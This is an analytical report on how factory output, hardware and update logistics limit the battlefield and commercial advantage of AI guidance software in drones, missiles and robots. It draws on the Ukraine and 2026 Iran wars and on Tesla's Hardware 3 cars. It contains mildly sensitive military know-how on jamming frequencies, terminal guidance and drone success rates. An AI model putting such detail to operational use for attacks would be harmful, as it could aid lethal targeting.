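# Physical production limits on AI advantage in drones, robots and weapons

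## What can be copied and what has to be built

Drones, guided missiles and robots each combine a machine with software. The machine is an airframe or a set of limbs, with motors, a battery or an engine, sensors and, in a weapon, a warhead. The software increasingly includes artificial intelligence (AI) models, programs that learn from data how to recognise objects, steer or plan. An army or a company with a better model can copy it at almost no cost to every compatible machine it owns, but someone has to build each machine from parts that others have already made.

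That difference limits how much advantage a lead in AI gives on a battlefield or in a warehouse. Most of the evidence comes from two wars. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies now carry out most of their strikes with drones. In the 2026 Iran war, which began with American and Israeli attacks on February 28 and stopped on April 8, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). The evidence from civilian robots is thinner because the industry is young.

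### The first copy and the next one

To train a model, a developer runs vast numbers of examples through it on specialised chips, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. This is expensive, and most of the money goes on work that never reaches customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Anthropic, a rival developer, spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure bill reached nearly $10 billion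 in the third quarter of 2026.

This money buys a file. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model that takes up about 700 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A second copy takes another card and the time to write the file to it. The programs that steer a cheap drone are far smaller, but nearly all of their cost also goes into the first copy.

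Running a copy takes chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, a large number but one limited by factory output. The limit is tighter on a drone. Davis calculates that a data-centre chip and a spare battery would add only about 1.5 kilograms, but that the drone's power supply could run the chip for roughly ten seconds. Most drones therefore leave the heavy computing to a ground station. Others carry an autonomy module, a small computer, sometimes with its own camera, that runs a compact guidance program on board. So a copy is nearly free only for a compatible machine, meaning one that already has the computer and sensors to use it.

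Unlike a copy of software, the ten-thousandth drone still needs a frame, motors, a battery, explosive and assembly labour. Practice and bulk buying bring the cost of each drone down, but only towards the price of those materials and labour. Denain and Rivière (2026) base their analysis in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* on this contrast. They argue that developers can deploy software "nearly instantly", while robot production would lag years behind even an overnight leap in what robots can do.

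### The machines

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small craft, usually with four rotors, whose pilot sees through its camera using goggles. The pilot normally flies it into a vehicle, a trench or a person, and it explodes. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, based on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers, officials and specialists, likens FPV drones to the infantry of Ukraine's drone force and puts Ukrainian output at 4.5 million a year by 2025. The drones are cheap, but a typical strike takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack.

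One-way attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres or more to a target and explode there, doing roughly the job of a cruise missile for much less money. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, put its price at $20,000 to $50,000 and its range at up to 2,000 kilometres. It is fairly easy to shoot down. Molloy reports that Ukraine stopped 92 percent of such drones in May 2026, though the few that get through a large raid can still wreck a power station. The United States reverse-engineered the Shahed to make its own version, called LUCAS, and took eighteen months to bring it through the Pentagon's purchasing system. A design can spread as information, but American factories still have to build every LUCAS.

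Interceptors, which destroy incoming missiles and drones, vary widely in price. A missile for the American Patriot air defence system costs about $4 million, and its maker, Lockheed Martin, produced only about 600 in 2025, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Interceptor drones, which chase other drones and ram, shoot or net them, cost $1,000 to $5,000, according to Molloy. They have short range and small explosive charges, and their crews need good radar to find a target at night or in fog, so the drones can take over only part of the Patriot's work. Ukrainian units use them against Shahed-type drones and slow reconnaissance drones.

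General-purpose robots are machines that could, in principle, do many kinds of manual work. The humanoid, with two arms and two legs, gets the most attention. It contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the torque a joint needs. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most of these can't yet do much useful work, and buyers want them largely for research or publicity. A good robot can be used repeatedly, whereas an FPV drone usually flies one attack, and this difference affects all the calculations that follow.

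### Jamming and terminal guidance

Most small drones depend on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and the other returning the camera picture. Many longer-range drones also navigate by satellite signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out these signals with radio noise. Most of today's unmanned machines crash or drift off course without the link to their operator, which CSIS calls a "tether".

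Drone crews change frequency to avoid jamming. In 2023 Ukrainian and Russian FPV drones worked mainly on two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, the range in use ran from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover all of it along the front. Some FPV drones instead send video and receive commands through a hair-thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool, so radio jamming can't break the connection. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosive, the fibre snags on trees, and every drone needs a spool.

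Terminal guidance deals with the same problem through software. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. A program on the autonomy module then looks for the marked object in each new camera frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre, and corrects the drone's course to bring it back. If jamming cuts the radio link over the last few hundred metres, the drone carries on. Because the pilot has already chosen the target, the program only needs to recognise and follow one object, which is much easier than searching a landscape and deciding what to attack. According to CSIS, no army has yet fielded a drone that handles every step from take-off to strike by itself, although Russia's V2U comes closest.

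Fibre-optic links and terminal guidance both defeat jamming during a drone's final approach. Each fibre drone uses up kilometres of new glass fibre. Engineers can copy a working guidance program onto any drone with a suitable module, but each module has to be built.

### An identity for total effect

A simple product keeps these things apart:

total effect = number of machines × share working and in place × effect per machine

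The first factor is the size of the fleet, meaning all the machines of one kind that an army or company has in service or in storage. The second is the fraction of them that are in working order, within reach of the job and have a crew to operate them. The third is what each of those machines achieves on average once launched or switched on. For a one-way weapon, this is the success rate (the share of launched weapons that have the intended effect on the target) multiplied by the value of one success. For a robot, it is the useful work done per hour multiplied by the hours worked.

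An earlier version of the idea appears in the *Final Summary Report* (1965) of WSEIAC, a US Air Force advisory committee. The report defined a weapon system's effectiveness as a function of its availability (its condition when a mission begins, at an unpredictable time), its dependability (its condition during the mission) and its capability (the results, given that condition). The committee insisted on a single overall measure because a recent set of requirements had listed the minimum acceptable probabilities separately. When it combined them, it found that a system could meet them all and still work fewer than 4 times in 100. Because these probabilities multiply, four stages that each go right 70 percent of the time all go right together only 24 percent of the time.

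Suppose an army has 1,000 FPV drones, 80 percent of them are working and in place, and 20 percent of those hit their target when launched, for a total of 160 hits. If new guidance software doubles the hit rate to 40 percent, the same fleet scores 320 hits, the same gain as buying another 1,000 drones. Better software is worth more to an army with more machines to run it on. An army with 10,000 drones and the same starting rates would gain 1,600 hits from the same update.

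Software acts most directly on the third factor, by helping a drone survive jamming, hold its aim or pick the more valuable of two targets. It can also help with the second by letting one pilot handle several drones, which puts more of the fleet to use, and it might detect a failing motor before take-off. But drones still need charged batteries and transport to the front. A software update does not immediately increase the number of machines. Over months or years, AI may help to design machines or run the plants that make them, but those gains still depend on factory production.

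Unlike the number of machines, the success rate also has an upper limit of 100 percent, so an army that starts at 20 percent can at most multiply its hits by five by raising it, and an army that starts at 50 percent can at most double them.

Davis makes this kind of calculation with real prices. One Javelin, the American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, costs as much as more than 130 FPV drones. If one drone in ten succeeds, those drones would have 13 times the effect for the same money. The comparison is useful but favours the drones, because it treats a hit by an FPV drone as equal to a hit by a much larger missile and leaves out labour. At three to six people per strike, 130 flights need far more labour than one Javelin shot. The identity also treats its three factors as independent, which they often aren't. When a defender can shoot down only so many drones at once, the late arrivals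 in a big raid have better odds than the early ones, so effect per machine rises with the number sent.

### Two expectations

Analysts draw opposite conclusions from cheap copying, and the disagreement comes down to which factor they expect to be scarce.

Some expect AI to free armies from choosing between quantity and accuracy. Accuracy used to come from expensive hardware or well-trained crews, so an army could afford a few good machines or a great many poor ones. If accuracy comes from software that can be copied, adding it costs the same for the cheapest airframe as for the most expensive. General James Rainey, who used to lead the US Army's Futures Command, has said that he spent his career having to choose between mass and precision and that soldiers no longer will. Davis, who quotes him, attributes the change mainly to cheap sensors and chips, with AI as one contributor. Horowitz calls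 the result "precise mass". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he attributes it to AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and guidance technology that is now about fifty years old, and he thinks essentially any country can achieve it. CSIS gives software a larger role. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and CSIS credits Delta, the program that coordinates them, with making them usable as a force. On this view, the side with better software wins more engagements and wins them faster.

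The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026) found that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots.

Others expect cheap copying to shift the contest to factories, because if one side can copy a good model for nothing, its rivals may soon have one too. Epoch AI notes that most research spending goes on finding out what works, so a competitor who learns the answer could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost, although its data from three companies neither confirm nor refute this. Once both sides have good software, the larger fleet has the advantage. The first days of the Iran war gave this argument some support. Horowitz and Kahn note that by March 2 the United Arab Emirates alone had reported 174 ballistic missiles and 689 drones aimed at it. The yearly output of about 600 Patriot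 interceptors has to supply every customer in the world. Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* concludes that the problem is now industrial scale, software integration and quickly turning battlefield lessons into mass production. Factories also become targets. An April 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, says the United States openly aims to destroy Iran's capacity to replace its weapons, and warns that China, with its far larger industry, would be a very different opponent. China also makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and robot joints, according to RUSI, a British defence institute.

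But small drones are easy to assemble. Another article in War on the Rocks counts roughly ten parts in an FPV drone, against 30,000 in a car, and estimates that assembling a billion drones would take about 1 percent of American car-assembly capacity. Its own figures imply closer to 3 percent, which is still a small share. The estimate covers only assembly and assumes a supply of motors, batteries and explosives. If those were just as easy to obtain, many countries could build all the drones they had crews for, and software quality would again matter more.

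## How an update reaches machines already built

Zvook is a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors that detects low-flying drones and cruise missiles by their sound. Each station costs about $500 and has microphones, a curved dish that concentrates the sound and a computer the size of a shoebox. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its recognition model, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. The team then upgrades all the stations remotely so they can recognise the new type.

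Few military updates come closer to free copying than this one. The stations stay in one place and already have a data link, which they use to send detections to Delta, Ukraine's coordination program, typically within 12 seconds. Some improvements still took new equipment. The ability to tell which direction a sound comes from arrived with a new generation of sensors as well as new models. An FPV drone is harder to update because it may sit switched off in a crate until its only flight.

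### The steps of an update

An update like Zvook's takes roughly eight steps. Developers collect field data, retrain the model on it, shrink the model to fit the machine's chip and test the result. They then sign the file, distribute it, install it and confirm that it is running.

The data used to train a drone's guidance program is mostly video. Ukrainian companies collect footage from their own front-line flights or take it from social media. They can also use a much larger collection maintained by the Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. People have to label what each image shows before a model can learn from it. The ministry had too few people for this, so volunteers and private firms helped. A manufacturer can request footage that matches its drone's altitude, camera type and resolution, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system. Small models can be retrained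 quickly because they need fewer examples and less computing.

Shrinking a model matters most when it starts out large. Tesla, the American carmaker, shrank its newest driving software because it was too large for Hardware 3, an older driving computer. 刘 (2026), in *数百万辆特斯拉HW3也可以用上FSD V14了，中国车型是否同步升级？*, describes the method, knowledge distillation. Engineers train a much smaller model to imitate the driving of the full model that runs on the newer computer. The small model has fewer internal numbers, so it fits the older chip, but it usually loses some of the original's ability. Tesla began releasing the smaller version, v14 Lite, on June 29, 2026. Hardware 3 cars had not received a major update since February 2025.

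Developers need to test a model on images it has never seen. The Avengers keep a separate set for this, showing a given Russian tank in different colours, under camouflage, behind bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. A model that had only memorised its training pictures would do badly on it. Developers can also try an update on a few real machines first. Tesla sent v14 Lite to a small group of American owners, paused, and resumed three weeks later with a fuller version, according to IT之家's *特斯拉重启HW3车型FSD v14 Lite推送，新增多项功能* (2026).

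The developer signs a file by using a secret key to compute a short code from it. The machine checks the code and refuses any file that someone has altered. The check is almost instant, but it matters for weapons because a forged update could disable every drone that accepted it. Ukrainian developers also encrypt the software on their drones to make captured ones harder to copy.

The last steps depend on the machine. A car with an internet connection can download the file, install it and report its new version number to the maker. A drone without an internet connection needs a person to connect it and record the update. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones—and They're Already Winning* that updates to TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, take minutes to install. Soldiers may also have to learn a new function, though CSIS found that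 training on autonomous features usually takes less than a day.

CSIS gives no times for testing, signing or confirming an update, so the total can't be calculated by adding up the steps. But Samuel Bendett, a specialist on Russian drones, said at CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) that the war had cut the wider cycle of developing, testing and evaluating an unmanned system from years to weeks, or at most several months. His estimate includes hardware, so a change to software alone should often take less time.

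### Small models on separate modules

Ukrainian developers mostly avoid the shrinking step by building small models from the start. They train each one on a limited set of images for a narrow job, so it can run on a small, cheap chip. This sacrifices less accuracy than one might expect. The Avengers found that several specialised models, each for footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, did much better than a single general one. However, narrow models need frequent retraining because they can fail when the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys.

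The companies sell this software in standalone autonomy modules, usually smaller than a bar of soap. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100 and consists of a camera and a small computer board. It fits between the two rails that normally hold the front camera on common FPV drone frames with 7-inch or 10-inch propellers. Its terminal guidance uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to fly the drone, and a small neural network that keeps correcting the target's outline as the target moves.

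VGI-9, another widely used system, shows that much of a module's value can lie in quite simple functions. Its targeting won't work unless the pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so a captured drone is less useful. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.

Because the module is separate from the airframe, developers can improve target recognition without redesigning the drone, and dozens of manufacturers can install the same product. Some modules also work on long-range drones and gun turrets. However, the supply of modules depends on chips and cameras that few drone makers produce.

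### Where copying stops

Many FPV drones have no computer that could run a guidance program, and their cameras are analogue. Crews still use analogue video widely because it is cheap and reliable, though the picture is poor. To add terminal guidance, a workshop has to fit a chip and often swap the camera for a digital one. CSIS calls these changes relatively simple, which is fair for one drone, but updating a warehouse of drones is harder because each one has to be modified.

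Skydio, an American drone maker, was limited by the radio in its older X2 drone. The radio used fixed frequencies, as US military requirements from the early 2010s allowed, and Russian jamming badly disrupted it in 2022. Skydio's engineers made more than 30 trips to Ukraine and used what they learned in a new drone, the X10D. Software did solve other problems. Skydio's system for flying without satellite navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the cameras picked up too few distinct features from higher up. Better algorithms and more flight data raised the limit to 300 metres.

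A model can also run well on a machine but give poor results because it was trained on footage from a different camera. Early in the invasion, the Avengers trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside Ukrainian roads to track Russian columns. After Russian forces withdrew from the north, there was much less traffic to watch, and the team turned to drone video. The angles, resolutions and apparent sizes of vehicles were different, so the team had to build new training data.

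A drone in a crate has no power and no network connection, so to update it someone has to unpack it, switch it on and plug it in. If that takes five minutes per drone, 10,000 drones need more than 800 hours of work. An organised depot can manage this, but it is awkward for front-line units that each store a few dozen drones in cellars and vans.

The variety of drone designs slows updates further. ZIR System, which makes its own autonomy module, has ready-made settings for standard quadcopters with propellers of 7 to 10 inches. For fixed-wing drones it supplies the wiring and components, but the manufacturer has to work out the weight balance and camera position. Fitting the kit to a new drone design takes several weeks to a month, and copying a file doesn't remove that engineering work. Ukraine's military approved 140 drone designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024. Many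 designs share a standard frame and teams can work in parallel, so the real delay is far shorter than the almost twelve years one team would need to work through them at a month each.

Finally, an update may need approval. Ukraine has started to register autonomy modules as separate items, under codes that follow NATO standards, so that the army can buy them in quantity. Approval is slower for civilian machines, because a failure can kill a bystander and there is no war to justify the risk. On Tesla's April earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk said that "rigorous validation" had limited the expansion of its driverless taxis (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). He planned to release driverless software to private owners gradually, as Tesla confirmed that each area was safe, and guessed that this would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026. By October, Tesla's head of AI was putting the date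 at around the second quarter of 2027.

### Tesla's older cars

The obstacle to updating Tesla's Hardware 3 cars is their computer. The cars have a permanent internet connection and owners who want the update, and one company controls both the software and the machine. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), Hardware 3 is in cars from early 2019 through early 2023. Estimates of the number on the road range from 3.5 million to 4 million. Many of their owners paid thousands of dollars for software that Tesla said would one day drive without supervision.

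In April 2026 Musk conceded that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" for this. The main reason is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. A driving model consists largely of stored numbers, and the processor needs them again each time it works through a new set of camera images. Roughly, then:

largest usable model = memory bandwidth ÷ runs per second

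Musk put the bandwidth of Hardware 3 at an eighth of its successor's. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, he added that the gap should have been only threefold, and blamed a flaw in a part of the chip that Tesla had licensed from another company. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) calculates the effect. Tesla's published figures are 68 gigabytes per second for Hardware 3 and 224 for Hardware 4, but an eighth of 224 is only 28. If the model has to run, say, 20 times a second, the older chip can handle about 1.4 gigabytes of model and the newer one about 11, and no update can increase the bandwidth. 刘 gives higher bandwidths for both computers, though in the same ratio.

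Tesla's stopgap is v14 Lite, which still needs a driver to watch the road. Even this smaller program has spread slowly. Older Model S and Model X cars with Intel processors first received it in mid-October, more than three months after its first release, and their version still lacked several parking functions (Schock, 2026, *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X*). In July, Tesla's Chinese customer service said that driver assistance there worked only with Hardware 4, and the company had not said whether Chinese owners of Hardware 3 cars would get v14 Lite. 刘 roughly estimates that these owners have nearly three in ten of the world's Hardware 3 cars.

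A Tesla with Hardware 3 needs a new computer and new cameras to be fully driverless. Musk said in April that service centres would be far too slow at installing them, and that Tesla would have to set up small factories in major cities. If those factories together converted 5,000 cars a day, four million cars would take 800 days. Tesla would also have to make four million computers and several times as many cameras.

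The company has since said little about the plan. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported in October that Tesla skipped a question about when owners would learn whether the upgrade was free. In December Musk raised the possibility of a discount on a new car for those who had bought the driving software, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), so owners who accepted would get the update by buying another car.

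### Drones that fly once

A one-way drone may never receive an update in service. New software can instead spread through the fleet as crews use up the old stock and factories replace it with drones that already have the new program. The time this takes is:

turnover time = stock ÷ daily use

An army that stocks 300,000 drones and uses 10,000 a day turns over its stock in 30 days. Bendett estimates that in 2024 Ukraine used about 1.5 million drones of all kinds, or roughly 4,100 a day, and Russia perhaps as many as 4 million, or roughly 11,000 a day. At those rates, a stock of 300,000 would have lasted Ukraine about 73 days and Russia about 27.

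How soon troops at the front notice the difference depends on the order in which the depot issues its drones, which the formula doesn't cover. Suppose factories make 10,000 drones a day, all with the new program, and the depot issues the same number, so the stock stays at 300,000. If the depot issues its oldest drones first, every drone it sends out in the first 30 days has the old program, and every drone after that has the new one. If it picks at random, the share of issued drones with the old program falls gradually, to about 37 percent after 30 days and 10 percent after 69. If it issues the newest first, crews get the new program at once, but the 300,000 old drones stay in reserve, where their batteries slowly deteriorate.

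If the drones in stock already have suitable modules, technicians can shorten the wait by updating only those about to leave storage. At five minutes each, updating 10,000 drones a day would take about 84 people working ten-hour shifts, and nearly every drone that flew would have the latest program. Long-range drones could be even easier to update. Before a flight, crews already load a route, often with more than 1,000 waypoints, and satellite images for the drone to compare with its camera view. They could presumably load a new guidance program in the same session.

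Drones without a guidance module have to be replaced or refitted in a workshop. The Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy now includes the TFL-1 module as standard in its 10-inch FPV drone, but this doesn't upgrade the ones it delivered earlier. Drones with modules were still a small part of Ukraine's supply in 2024, so better guidance was then spreading mainly through hardware deliveries.

A reusable machine, such as a car, a reconnaissance drone or a warehouse robot, can receive one update after another, and each improvement applies to every hour it works from then on. But it keeps its original computer for years. The first Hardware 3 cars are now seven years old, and Tesla is still shrinking its AI models to run on them. By contrast, an army that used 10,000 one-way drones a day could move its whole stock to a better chip in a month or so, if its factories could get 10,000 of those chips every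 day.

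## How guidance software changes the drones needed per target

Better guidance lets a crew hit the same target with fewer drones. The saving depends on the success rate, p. If p is 0.15, a thousand launches bring about 150 successes, or one for every 6.7 drones. In general:

average drones per success = 1 ÷ p

At a success rate of 0.75, the average falls to about 1.3 drones per target. This assumes the crew can see the result of every attack and stop after the first success.

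Sometimes a crew has to launch several drones together, perhaps because a convoy will soon be out of range, and the commander must decide in advance how many are enough. Each drone fails with probability 1 − p. If the failures are independent, n drones all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence of at least one success, that number must be no more than 0.05. Solving for n, with c as the confidence wanted, gives:

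drones for confidence c = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

For 95 percent confidence, the commander needs 19 drones when p is 0.15 (18.4 rounded up) and three when p is 0.75 (2.2 rounded up). That is a more than sixfold drop, while the average number needed falls only fivefold.

In practice, though, drones often fail for the same reason. If a jammer beside the target stops every piloted drone, sending more of them doesn't help. If one target in five has such a jammer, no number of piloted drones can raise the commander's confidence of a hit above 80 percent. A drone whose software can finish the attack without a radio link still has a chance against the jammed targets.

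Because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, better guidance can multiply the successes per drone by at most 1/p, where p is the starting rate. For an army that starts at 0.15, the limit is 6.7 times. Going from 0.15 to 0.75 saves 5.3 drones per success, and going from 0.75 to 1 saves only another third of a drone. An army that already has good guidance therefore can't expect the next guidance program to make up for a serious shortage of drones.

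### Stages that software cannot improve

In practice the ceiling is lower, because a drone also needs working motors and enough explosive. In a simple four-stage chain, the drone must fly without a fault, keep its guidance until impact, hit the target, and carry a warhead strong enough to disable it. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Stage | Can guidance software improve it? | Piloted | Good guidance | Perfect guidance |
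|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthy | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keeps guidance | Yes | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Hits | Yes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Warhead suffices | No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Success rate** | | **0.11** | **0.46** | **0.54** |
| **Drones per success** | | **8.8** | **2.2** | **1.9** |

Good guidance multiplies the success rate by about four. Perfect guidance would add only another 17 percent, bringing the total gain to a factor of 4.8, which is 1 divided by the product of the two stages software can improve (0.3 × 0.7). Once guidance is good, a better warhead raises the success rate more than further guidance improvements would. Raising the last stage from 0.6 to 0.8 would lift the well-guided drone's success rate from 0.46 to 0.62, but a heavier charge may need a larger airframe and battery.

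The stages also affect one another. A good pilot aims for thin armour, such as the rear of a tank's turret, while software that tracks the whole tank may steer the drone into thicker armour. If this cut the warhead stage's success rate from 0.6 to 0.5, the well-guided drone would succeed 38 percent of the time and the army would need 2.6 drones per disabled tank. The Ukrainian targeting system VGI-9 partly avoids the problem by letting the pilot nudge the drone towards a weak spot during the final approach, if the radio link still works.

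### The CSIS figures

The best-known estimates of real success rates come from the March 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, which draws on dozens of interviews. Front-line operators told her that missions by small, cheap FPV drones typically have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent. Even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 percent.

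FPV drones are hard to fly because the pilot controls tilt, turn and power by hand, often with a signal delay of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Hills and buildings can block the radio signal, and portable Russian jammers protect valuable vehicles within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Terminal guidance helps with all of these problems if the pilot can lock on to the target before losing the signal.

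With this kind of guidance, CSIS estimates, the success rate rises from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. Crews can often reach their objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The formulas turn the rates into these numbers of drones:

| Kind of FPV mission | Success rate reported by CSIS | Average drones per success | Drones for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
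| Most piloted missions | 10–15% | 6.7–10 | 19–29 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 5–9 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | 2–3 |

The "eight or nine" figure fits the success rates that operators gave for ordinary missions. CSIS's summary that guidance makes success three to four times more likely fits only crews that start near 20 percent, because raising the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent multiplies it by 3.5 to 8. For highly skilled pilots, reaching 75 percent with guidance would multiply the rate by only about 1.5 to 2.5.

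Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed with the rates, which makes it less likely that a single seller made them up. But the rates were estimates given in interviews, and some came from the industry that sells guidance systems. A controlled comparison would send similar crews against similar targets, with and without the module, and count every launch.

The 70 to 80 percent success rate that interviewees gave CSIS for guided drones looks more like a hit rate than a rate of destroyed targets. According to CSIS, crews expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench but may miss the weakest point. The illustrative chain supports this reading. Without the warhead stage, it gives 19 percent for the piloted drone and 77 percent for the guided one, both within CSIS's ranges. With the warhead stage, the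 drones disable their targets 11 and 46 percent of the time. Even if the CSIS figures are right about hits, an army could still need about two guided drones to disable each vehicle.

Other published claims are lower than a fivefold gain. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told Litnarovych in September 2025 that the company's TFL-1 module had made drone strikes two to four times as effective. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that BFBS Forces News, a British military broadcaster, cited data in May 2026 suggesting that AI targeting could make inexperienced operators up to four times as effective. Azhnyuk's company sells the module, and the BFBS figure is a maximum for inexperienced operators, who have the most to gain.

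Even a small improvement would pay for the module. Adding it lowers the cost per success whenever:

new success rate ÷ old success rate > 1 + (module price ÷ drone price without it)

Vyriy's 10-inch drone with TFL-1 costs 18,500 hryvnias, roughly $400, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). If the module makes up $100 of that, the top of CSIS's range, the success rate has to rise by only a third, from 15 to 20 percent, to cover its cost. At CSIS's success rates, the cost per hit would fall from $2,000 to about $530. For a skilled pilot who already hits half the time, the rate would have to reach 67 percent to break even.

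### Doubts from the front line

Other reports from around the same time were much less encouraging. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting daily, concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither army had used AI drones at scale. The report quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still considered it "raw". He said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. On quadcopters, he said, it had trouble following moving targets, and crews struggled to get close enough to use it because FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres away.

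CSIS reports that target recognition works from an average of one kilometre in combat. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report that TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. Even 400 metres is beyond the reach of a portable jammer beside the target. But the head of another Ukrainian drone maker said in 2024 that Russia had placed jammers along the front line, so drones could lose contact soon after launch, before the pilot had a target to mark. Terminal guidance can't help those drones. In the illustrative chain, 70 percent of piloted drones lose their guidance. If half of those losses happen before the pilot can lock on, software can raise the success rate at that stage only to 0.65. The overall success rate is then 0.32 instead of 0.46, and the army needs 3.2 drones per success.

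Accounts also differ on how often drones with guidance software hit their targets. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* summarises reporting by the technology journalist David Hambling. Developers told him that their drones hit 80 percent of targets. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, identified only as Michael, had tried the technology "a couple of times" with inconclusive results. It locked on only when the target stood out clearly from the background, and summer conditions made this especially difficult. Michael thought a skilled pilot with good, properly adjusted equipment could match the developers' 80 percent.

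A couple of tests is very little evidence, since a program that hit 80 percent of its targets would still miss at least once in three flights about half the time. But Michael's view of skilled pilots suggests a limit on the gain. If the best crews already do that well, terminal guidance mainly helps everyone else. Performance also depends on the target. Hambling reported that the programs had trouble following soldiers in woodland, while Michael expected them to work well against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. An average hit rate across all these targets would therefore be of little use to a commander.

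*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025, complaining that standard FPV drones were highly susceptible to jamming. His complaint is about drones without terminal guidance, so it supports CSIS's low rate for those drones and doesn't contradict its high rate for drones with guidance.

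Axe argues that the technology has since largely solved Jajcay's problem. He says large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front. According to Velhan, one initially sceptical front-line unit ordered a first batch of TFL-1 modules after a demonstration. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet, a Russian fixed-wing attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Hambling later reported that Russia seemed to have fixed such faults and was using lock-on in about a third of Lancet attacks.

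Growing orders are only indirect evidence about success rates. The module is cheap enough that an army should keep buying it even if it raises the rate from 15 percent to just over 20. The orders strongly suggest that terminal guidance works, but they don't confirm a rate of 70 or 80 percent.

### The share of drones fitted

The average for a whole fleet depends on how many drones have the module. If f is the share fitted:

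average success rate = rate without module + f × (rate with module − rate without)

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-equipped drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered that year. If the success rate is 0.15 without AI guidance and 0.75 with it, these drones raise the fleet's average from 0.150 to 0.153, which means only 2 percent more hits. Bondar told Breaking Defense, in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, that the true number of AI-guided drones might be much higher. Even if it was ten times higher, the average would have been only 0.18.

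Bondar also estimated that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense said this would "easily" mean a twelvefold increase in killing power, which is far too high. Fitting guidance to half the fleet would raise the average hit rate from 0.15 to 0.45, a threefold increase. To reach a twelvefold increase, Ukraine would also need four times as many drones. Even perfect guidance on every drone would multiply hits by only 6.7 if the number of drones stayed the same.

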